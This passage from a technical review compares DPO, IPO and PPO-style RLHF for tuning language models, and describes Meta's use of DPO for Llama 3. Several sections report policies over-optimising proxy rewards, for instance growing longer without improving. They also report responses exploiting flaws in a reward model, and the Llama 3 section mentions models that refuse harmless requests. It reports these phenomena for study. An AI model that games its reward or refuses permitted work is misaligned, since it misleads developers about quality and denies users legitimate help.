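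The third response doesn't appear in this expression. Any policy with $b$ near zero has a loss near zero, including one that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90%. PPO-style RLHF can't converge to that policy, because its optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the zero makes the example look like a trick. But the same loss appears without it. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The first two reference probabilities are equal and still cancel. With beta at 0.1, these two policies have the same loss:

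| First response | Second response | Third response | Margin | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 0% | 1% | 2.3 | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.095 | 3.89 |

RLHF treats the two policies very differently because it applies its penalty to responses that the policy generates. A policy that gives the third response 90% probability will generate it 90% of the time, and each time the log-ratio of 4.5 subtracts 0.45 from the reward. The first response has a log-ratio of −1.6, which adds 0.16. This policy can therefore be optimal only if the reward model scores the third response 0.61 higher than the first. If the reward model scores them equally, the optimal policy gives the third response 2% probability.

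The penalty protects less than the original example suggests. A reward gap of 0.61 corresponds to a 65% preference, and a reward model that has never seen the third response could easily make an error of that size. With beta at 0.5, the error would have to be about 3. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach from a well-fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. They also prove that DPO has further solutions that PPO can't reach, though this part of the proof depends on the zero.

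It's also unclear how often training would reach such a solution. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, and the third response's probability would end up below 1%. The risk arises because the responses share parameters, so an update to one response's score changes the others.

Two small experiments show that DPO can raise the probability of responses outside the preference pairs. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight possible responses, with preference pairs for only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov,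 Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on a single pair of short action sequences. Both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the pair gained substantial probability.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement does harm only if the probability lost by the chosen response goes to bad responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

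Their first experiments used prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single word. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen words, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected words | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
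|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |

The enormous fall in the last row is benign. In the other three rows, the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings, and words with the opposite meaning gained probability.

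The reason lies in how a model scores words. Each word's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector the model computes for the current position. To widen the margin, the update moves the position's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including whatever makes "No" a negative answer.

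An invented example with two numbers per word makes this concrete. Let the first number measure how negative a word is and the second how emphatic, with No at (1.5, 0), Never at (2, 1) and Yes at (−2, 0). No minus Never is (−0.5, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of No by −0.75, that of Never by −2 and that of Yes by +1. If the probabilities were 85%, 5% and 10% before the step, they are 59%, 1% and 40% after it. The log-probability of No has risen by 1.25 relative to Never, so the loss has fallen, but most of the lost probability has gone to Yes. (Training also changes the word vectors, which normally pushes the chosen word back up.)

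For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much displacement a pair will cause:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,\,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers picked sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of this score and trained on each set separately. The chosen responses gained log-probability at low scores and lost more of it as the score rose. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in these tests, although *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had suggested that pairs separated by only a few edits cause it.

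Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and another model labelled them, preferring refusals. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of both and raised the probability of answers that complied with the request.

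The models generated these pairs themselves, so on-policy data don't prevent this failure. In separate runs, training on pairs of two refusals and training on pairs of two compliant answers both reduced refusals. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues got safer DPO models on SafeRLHF when they removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

Pal and colleagues, Meta (for Llama 3) and several other groups add some form of likelihood term to the loss, which penalises a low log-probability for the chosen response. Even a small coefficient can change which policy has the lower loss. In the earlier numerical example, the policy at −56 and −63 had a loss only 0.062 lower than the one at −47 and −52, while its chosen response was 9 lower in log-probability. A coefficient of 0.007 would have reversed the order. The drawback is that the model also learns to imitate the chosen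 responses, which aren't always good. In the Zephyr control run, fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone lowered the MT-Bench score.

In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the fall. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after correcting for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Such severe filtering may be acceptable for a narrow goal such as refusal, but it would discard most of an expensive general-purpose dataset.

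A fall in the chosen log-probability isn't always a fault, however. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble samples from it. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

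The average log-ratio of the chosen responses must therefore fall below zero whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, even if the policy improves. In the 2024 summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rate rose at first and then declined as the chosen responses lost more probability by this measure.

### Margins without a limit

Most datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect on the optimal policy. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap between their rewards. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by the exponential of that gap divided by beta, so the rejected response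 gets zero probability, whatever the value of beta.

Small samples have the same effect when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three labelers will all choose the same response about half the time.

A reward model also needs infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but in practice it underfits because developers regularise it. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF because it keeps the reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. How well underfitting protects RLHF depends on the reward gap and beta. With beta at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 still multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 22,000.

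The DPO loss has no finite minimum, so practitioners usually rely on early stopping. For one pair under plain gradient descent, with log-probability gradients of roughly constant size, the weight on the update shrinks like $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows. The margin therefore increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to it. Because the margin is beta times the gap between the two log-ratios, that gap widens by about 23 when beta is 0.1 and by about 4.6 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta thus limits how far the policy drifts in a run of a given length, but it doesn't give the loss a finite minimum. Optimisers such as AdamW can also weaken the slowdown in margin growth because they enlarge steps when gradients are small.

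Azar and colleagues propose a loss called IPO that does have a finite minimum. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss for a pair, as given in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is

$$\left(\beta\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the difference between the log-ratios is 5, and it rises again if the difference gets larger. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with a handful of actions, where it avoided the overfitting they saw with DPO. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, since it too depends only on that difference. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO in their single-word experiments.

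### Over-optimisation and longer answers

RLHF policies also deteriorate when training optimises them too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that its policies would deteriorate in the same way.

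In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, with seven values of beta for each loss. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell. Most runs with a weak constraint peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data, before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorisation through repetition can't explain such an early decline.

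They fitted the win rate with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setup, and the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was about half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this formula. The data therefore support the rise and fall more than this particular formula.

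The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately. For a given beta, IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO runs showed little or no decline. It is not known whether much larger models decline as early. Zephyr's chat scores kept improving through three passes over the training data, so the best stopping point evidently depends on the data, the settings and the measure of quality.

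Length is one feature that a policy can over-optimise. If the chosen responses are longer in most pairs, the policy can widen most margins by making long responses more likely in general, without learning what made any particular answer better. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, while the win rate stopped improving partway through.

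One proposed remedy is to correct for length in the training objective. When Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it improved length-adjusted win rates but didn't prevent the eventual decline, and may have made it worse. Under tight KL constraints, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Length therefore can't be the only feature that DPO exploits.

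The researchers also measured how well the length of a generated response predicted its log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs held closer to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. If so, raising beta to prevent drift could tie more of the remaining change to length.

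*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer remedy called PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, favouring responses on which they agree. A response that gained probability by accident in one policy is less likely to gain it in all of them. PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover what a single good policy would write, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO require coverage of every possible policy. The proof applies to policies that can set each response's probability independently, which a language model can't do, and training several policies takes more compute.

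### When the policy can't represent the optimum

DPO's derivation relies on the same independence. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that without this independence, DPO can fail even when comparisons are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the loss is perfectly minimised.

In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta=0$, so all three are equally likely under it. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of $\theta$ makes both A and B more likely than C.

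Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of the time, so the ideal margin between them is 1. That margin equals $\beta\theta$, so with $\beta=2$ the loss is lowest at $\theta=0.5$. The table shows this case and two others with the same $\beta$.

| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
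| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

When most pairs compare A with C, DPO makes the best response much less likely and lowers the expected reward, even though it learns something true about A and C from nearly every pair. The same loss improves the policy when most pairs compare A with B. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the closest fit to the true reward that its policy can express, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. If no exact fit exists, the mix of comparisons determines which errors remain. RLHF instead weights each response's reward by how often the policy generates that response, so B's high reward counts even if people rarely compared B, provided the reward model has learned that reward.

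The reference model gives each of the three responses a third of the probability, so good coverage doesn't prevent this failure. But the policy in this example has only one parameter, which is an extreme case. The general analysis also assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas practitioners usually choose about 0.1. It therefore remains uncertain how much this problem affects large language models.

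Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds to the margin an adjustable number for each response. A penalty restricts these numbers to directions that, near the reference model, wouldn't change the RLHF solution, so they can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with the method of Pal and colleagues, and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain of 14 points is surprisingly large for training on general chat preferences. Some of it may come from answers in a more usable format, so the result needs independent confirmation.

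Limits on what a model can represent don't always favour RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first treat the case of unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better |

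DPO does better than RLHF when only the reward model is too limited, because RLHF then optimises the policy for the wrong score. If the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO with fresh samples can beat both. Fresh samples don't always help if only the policy is too limited.

Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to have an advantage over DPO when data is limited. A reward model scores only the finished response. A DPO policy spreads that score over the tokens, so each token's probability depends on how all possible continuations would turn out under the reference model. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. They prove this for a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while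 DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. The better rate requires a search over sets of features that takes a lot of computation. They also analyse a method that needs less computation, but its guaranteed rate is slower than DPO's $d/n$ in large samples, so the practical advantage is less certain than the theorem suggests.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when the policy was weak and the reward was perfect, and DPO with fresh samples did better when the policy was full and the reward model was weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became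 scarce.

They also use the theory to interpret earlier studies. It fits the programming results of Xu and colleagues, where PPO received exact test results. They attribute DPO's success in the original paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, to a weak reward model. This is less convincing, because DPO also beat PPO in that paper's film-review test when PPO used the true reward.

### What to watch during a run

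The loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs are poor guides to quality. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 summarisation runs, neither was closely related to DPO's win rate.

The average log-probability of the chosen responses is more informative than the loss, especially on pairs held out of training. Some decline is normal, but comparing it with runs at other values of beta helps show whether it is unusually large. The margin should be logged on the same held-out pairs. If it levels off there while the training margin keeps climbing, further steps mostly fit individual labels. The spread of the margins is also worth recording, because the average can look reasonable even when a few margins are enormous.

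Other problems appear only in text the policy generates. Sampling a few hundred responses to a fixed set of prompts several times during each pass shows whether answers are getting longer. Scoring the same responses under the policy and the reference model gives their average log-ratio, which estimates the KL divergence that RLHF would penalise. In the three-response example, the two policies have the same loss and margin, but this average is 0.7 for one and 3.9 for the other.

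Someone also has to read the samples or measure the behaviour the training was meant to change. In the safety experiment, the loss fell as intended, and only a count of refusals showed that the models had become less safe. The test prompts should include some from training pairs with two similar responses, and some on topics the preference data don't cover.

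## How Llama 3 used DPO, 2024

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and finished training each one with DPO. The largest has nearly six times as many parameters as Tülu 2 70B. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), uses the shorter name Llama 3 for these models.

Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models on 18 April. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, Meta trained them with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. *Llama 3*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, lists the same methods and notes that only DPO was new since Llama 2. For the July models, Meta names supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO, but not PPO.

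### One round of training

Meta repeated the same steps in six rounds. At the start of each round, annotators held conversations with the models and compared two responses at each turn. The responses came from different models, which could vary in training data and methods, so the pairs covered a wider range of strengths. Annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it, either by hand or by giving the model feedback, so some prompts had three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts harder in the areas where the models lagged.

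Meta then trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from the pretrained language model. Llama 2's reward-model loss had included an extra term that pushed the two scores further apart when the preference was stronger. Grattafiori and colleagues dropped this term because it helped less as the data grew.

The next step was rejection sampling. For each prompt collected during annotation, the best recent chat model typically generated between 10 and 30 responses, and Meta kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The best-of-128 baseline of Rafailov and colleagues repeats this kind of selection for every question. Meta selected responses once and trained on them, so the finished model needs to generate only one response per question. Meta skipped this step for tool use, such as web searches, because it had not improved results on the relevant benchmarks.

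Supervised fine-tuning used the selected responses, synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models, it ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, so each round apparently began afresh instead of continuing from the previous round's chat model. If so, gains carried over from one round to the next mainly through the data that the better models helped produce.

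Meta then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on pairs that people had labelled. Finally, it averaged the parameters of DPO models from several runs with different data or settings, as it did with the reward models and the fine-tuned models. The published DPO settings therefore describe the runs that were averaged, not a single run that produced Llama 3.

Meta used Llama 3's reward model only to select training data, not for reinforcement learning. The reward model picked the responses for the policy to imitate and helped filter other examples, with scores in the top quarter counting as high quality. Unlike the reward model in Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO runs, it didn't label the DPO pairs.

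Using a reward model this way limits the harm that its errors can do, because it can only choose among responses that the chat model already writes. The KL divergence between the best of $n$ samples and the model that wrote them is at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 30. For comparison, the PPO runs in the film-review test of Rafailov and colleagues had target divergences from 3 to 12. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but picking the best of 30 is a mild form of optimisation. A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model has to turn up by chance before it can do any damage, whereas PPO actively makes such responses more likely.

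### Which pairs went into DPO

Meta trained the reward model on every batch of preference data collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. The best models from the previous round had written the responses in those batches, so the pairs resembled what the current policy would write. A reward model must score many kinds of responses, so old pairs remain useful for training it. For DPO, an old pair may consist of two responses that the policy would no longer produce, and changing their probabilities has little effect on the responses it does produce.

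These pairs were recent but not strictly on-policy. The two responses in each pair came from different models, and the policy being trained was a newly fine-tuned model. The pairs also stayed fixed during the run, so Llama 3's DPO was offline training, repeated with new data in each round.

Meta also discarded near-ties, using only pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better" for both reward modeling and DPO. Annotators are most likely to disagree about weaker preferences, and Chen and colleagues had obtained better summaries after removing apparent ties.

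The table compares the human preference data with the supervised fine-tuning data. The preference figures cover all the preference data Meta collected for post-training, so the recent batches used for DPO may have had a somewhat different mix.

| Type of data | Share of comparisons | Average response in comparisons | Share of fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 271 tokens | 52.7% |
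| Coding | 6.9% | 463 tokens | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 130 tokens | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 421 tokens | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | – | 8.1% |
| Long context | – | – | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 284 tokens | 100% |

General English, which includes knowledge questions and requests with precise instructions, made up over four fifths of the preference comparisons but only about half of the fine-tuning examples. Coding, reasoning and tool use therefore depended more on supervised fine-tuning than on preferences. Comparisons averaged 1,042 tokens, most of them from earlier turns of the conversation. Grattafiori and colleagues report that their human data contained millions of instructions and preference judgements, but they give no separate figure for DPO.

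Meta set beta to 0.1, as in the original paper. The learning rate was 0.00001, the same as for Meta's supervised fine-tuning, but ten times the original DPO value and 20 times Zephyr's. This is surprising because practitioners had found that DPO works best with very low rates. The effect of a learning rate depends on the batch size and the number of steps, and Meta published neither for DPO, except that it took fewer steps than supervised fine-tuning. The same rate may therefore not work well in a different setup.

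### Tokens that both responses share

Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. The first was to exclude formatting tokens, the special tokens that mark where a message begins, where it is sent and where it ends. Llama 3 can send several messages in one turn, such as one to a Python interpreter and then one to the user, so these tokens can also appear in the middle of a response.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The chosen response is "Paris" and the rejected one is "Lyon", and both end with the token that closes a message. The reference model gives that token a probability of 80% after either word. During training, the policy could raise it to 90% after "Paris" and lower it to 20% after "Lyon". The two log-ratios for this token alone are then

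$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}=0.12\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=-1.39$$

With beta at 0.1, they add 0.15 to the margin. The loss falls, but the policy has only learned that it should usually keep writing after "Lyon", and has learned nothing about capitals. The policy uses the same parameters to end every other message, so it can also become less likely to stop at the end of good responses.

Shared tokens at the very start of both responses, such as an opening marker, don't cause this problem because their gradients cancel. The closing token's gradients don't cancel because it follows different text in each response.

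Masking removes these tokens from both sums of log-probabilities, so they contribute nothing to the margin. Without the mask, Grattafiori and colleagues saw models repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They suggest that the loss was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once, and the example is consistent with this hypothesis. Ordinary words that occur in both responses face the same conflict, but closing tokens occur in every pair and control the length of every message, so errors in them are unusually noticeable.

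### The likelihood term and its coefficient

The second change was a likelihood term on the chosen responses, with a coefficient of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO,\,masked}}-0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Meta added the likelihood term to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the chosen responses from losing probability (likelihood displacement). The term may also make up for masking the formatting tokens in the DPO loss. If it includes those tokens, the policy still learns to produce them in good responses, without the contrast between chosen and rejected responses that led Meta to mask them.

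The strength of the likelihood term depends on whether Grattafiori and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the tokens, as the formula does, or averaged them over the length of the response. They don't specify which. At the start of training, DPO pushes up each token of the chosen response with a strength of beta times 0.5, or 0.05. The table compares this with the two versions of the likelihood term for a response of 284 tokens.

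| | Push on each chosen token |
|---|---|
| DPO, margin 0 | 0.05 |
| DPO, margin 5 | 0.0007 |
| Likelihood term, summed | 0.2 |
| Likelihood term, averaged over 284 tokens | 0.0007 |

If Meta summed the log-probabilities, the likelihood term started out four times as strong as DPO's upward push, and the procedure was close to supervised fine-tuning with a contrast added. If Meta averaged them, the term started out about a seventieth as strong as that push and matched it only when a pair's margin reached about 5.

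Summing or averaging the term changes how strongly it counteracts displacement, so "DPO with a coefficient of 0.2" can describe two quite different methods. In the earlier example of two policies whose DPO losses differ by 0.062, the summed term would add a penalty of 1.8 to the policy with the less likely chosen response, easily reversing their order. Averaged over 284 tokens, the penalty would be only 0.006, too small to reverse it.

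Grattafiori and colleagues say that both changes stabilised training, but they publish no comparison of runs with and without them. Razin and colleagues provide better evidence for the likelihood term, because their refusal experiment included a run without it.

### Long documents, safety and images

Llama 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens of text, far more than a typical preference example contains. Fine-tuning only on short examples had badly damaged the model's ability to use long documents, so Meta mixed in 0.1% of synthetic long-context data, with examples averaging about 38,000 tokens. DPO on short examples alone did not harm this ability when the fine-tuned model was already good at long-context tasks, so Meta kept the standard recipe. Grattafiori and colleagues suspect this is because DPO took few training steps. Not needing long preference examples saved a great deal of work, because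 few people will read two answers about a whole code repository and choose between them.

In safety training, Meta tried to reduce two kinds of error: answers that break its safety policies and refusals of harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning produced much of the improvement, and DPO reinforced it. The preference data included adversarial prompts and "borderline" ones, which sound suspicious but are harmless, such as asking how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Without the borderline prompts, a model could do well on the adversarial pairs by refusing everything. Meta adjusted the data mixture by experiment and used different mixtures for different model sizes.

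Meta found DPO particularly effective when the two responses in a safety pair were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their vectors had almost no similarity. This agrees with the theory of likelihood displacement. Orthogonal vectors make the first term of Razin and colleagues' similarity score zero, so the score is low and little displacement should follow. Both results favor pairs with dissimilar responses, though Meta gives no figures and its embedding may not be the same as the internal vectors in that score.

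Meta also used DPO in experimental versions of Llama 3 that could interpret images. Some of the rejected responses in the preference data came from rejection sampling. Others were good responses into which a language model had inserted small errors, such as a wrong object or a mistake in a calculation. For these models, Meta got better human ratings when it updated the reference model as a moving average of the policy than when it kept the reference model frozen. Xu and colleagues had made the same change to PPO. In DPO, the change shrinks the margins as the reference model moves toward the policy, so pairs that had lost weight in training regain some of it. The policy can then learn more from the same data, though it no longer has a fixed reference.

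In every round, human evaluators preferred the DPO version of these image models to the fine-tuned model it was trained from. Meta published no such comparison for the text models, so DPO's own contribution to them is unknown.

### Meta's reason for preferring DPO

Grattafiori and colleagues explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO but chose DPO because it "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better". The improvement was clearest on tests of instruction following such as IFEval, which has about 500 instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. They also describe reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale.

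The paper includes no ablation to support its sentence comparing DPO with PPO. It omits the scores for both methods, the PPO settings, the model sizes compared, and how much each method was tuned. The finished 405B model scores 88.6 on IFEval, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.0 and GPT-4o at 85.6. That score reflects the whole training procedure, so it doesn't show whether PPO would have done better than DPO.

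The report omits its PPO settings, which is a serious gap because Xu and colleagues had shown how much they matter. A weak PPO setup at Meta could explain the reported result. However, Meta had already used PPO for Llama 2 and for the Llama 3 models it released in April, so the team at least had a version that worked well enough to ship.

In Interconnects' *frontier model post training*, Lambert quotes a fuller explanation from a member of the post-training team. The team member said that the loop of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO had performed best empirically, was reproducible, and let groups working on coding, mathematics and other skills proceed separately and feed their data into the same procedure. This is a good reason for a large organisation to choose DPO, even if a carefully tuned PPO run scored a point higher. Lambert himself thinks DPO scales more easily but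 online reinforcement learning has a higher ceiling.

The sentence is therefore reasonable evidence that DPO was the better choice for Meta in 2024, given its data, staff and schedule, but weak evidence that DPO is the better algorithm when both methods get the same data and equally careful tuning.

### How this fits with the studies that favour PPO

Meta's claim about instruction following hardly conflicts with the academic results. Ivison and colleagues found almost no average difference between the two methods in that skill, so a modest DPO lead on IFEval would not contradict their result.

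Cost explains more of the disagreement. PPO's extra compute, roughly ninefold in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, becomes very expensive at 405 billion parameters. In the standard 16-bit format, the model is too large for a machine with eight H100 processors, so Grattafiori and colleagues spread it over 16 processors on two machines merely to generate text. Four networks of that size would have 1.6 trillion parameters in total, compared with 0.8 trillion for DPO's two. (A smaller reward model and value network would reduce the first figure.)

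Meta still had to generate a lot of text, since rejection sampling needs 10 to 30 responses per prompt, but it could generate all of it before training began and on separate machines. In PPO, generation and training have to take turns or run in close coordination. DPO therefore made the last stage simpler, and that stage took less compute.

Meta's newly collected human comparisons were also better data than the fixed public datasets used in most academic DPO runs. In a dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, repeated rounds of DPO closed much of the gap with PPO, even though a reward model supplied the labels. Six rounds with human labels might close more of it, but nobody has published a test of this, and very few organisations could pay for one.

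PPO's large lead on programming problems, where test results supplied its reward, is the hardest result to reconcile with Meta's choice of DPO. Llama 3 received most of its feedback from tests before DPO started. Meta had the model write about a million coding dialogues, ran the programs against tests the model had also written, and gave the model the error messages when a program failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. Meta used only dialogues that passed every check for supervised fine-tuning. This feedback seems to have been necessary, because training the 405B model on its own unchecked output had brought no benefit and sometimes made it worse. For mathematics, Meta similarly filtered the model's step-by-step solutions by whether they reached the correct answer.

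Llama 3's strong coding scores don't contradict Xu and colleagues, because the model didn't have to learn programming from DPO. The scores also don't show that DPO can replace reinforcement learning when a program can check the answer, because Meta used its tests to select examples for the model to imitate and published no run that used the same tests as a reward.

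## DPO on freshly sampled responses

PPO differs from DPO both in its update rule and in training on responses the policy has just generated. Most of the 2024 comparisons changed both at once. Xu and colleagues closed a little over 60% of the gap with PPO on dialogue by running repeated rounds of DPO on new samples, which suggested that much of PPO's lead came from its data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. DPO on fresh samples performed about as well as a newer method related to PPO, while DPO on samples from the starting model performed much worse than both.

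### The online procedure

Online DPO repeats a short cycle:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Label.** A reward model, another language model or an answer checker picks a chosen and a rejected response.
3. **Update.** The training program applies the ordinary DPO loss to these pairs and treats the sampled text as fixed data.
4. **Refresh.** The updated policy writes the next responses. The reference model either stays frozen or becomes a recent copy of the policy.

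Refreshing after every update makes the procedure fully online. Semi-online DPO refreshes every few updates, and iterative DPO, including Llama 3's six rounds, usually refreshes only after a full pass through the data or more.

As long as the reference model stays frozen, fresh samples don't change the policy that DPO is aiming for. Moving the reference model does. If every round reached its optimum $\pi_t$ and that policy became the next reference model, the formula for the optimal policy would apply again each time:

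$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A single round with beta divided by $t$ has the same optimum. In the earlier example with three responses and beta at 1, ten rounds would raise the probability of the best response from 10% to 99.99%. Each refresh of the reference model therefore weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model.

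*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for a toy policy that answers with a number drawn from a normal distribution. After $t$ rounds, the error of its average answer and the variance of its answers have both shrunk to $\beta/(\beta+2t\sigma_0^2)$ of their initial values, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance.

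Online DPO still needs no value network. With a reward model as the labeller, it uses three networks, one fewer than PPO and one more than offline DPO. Replacing the reward model with an answer checker reduces this to two, the same as offline DPO.

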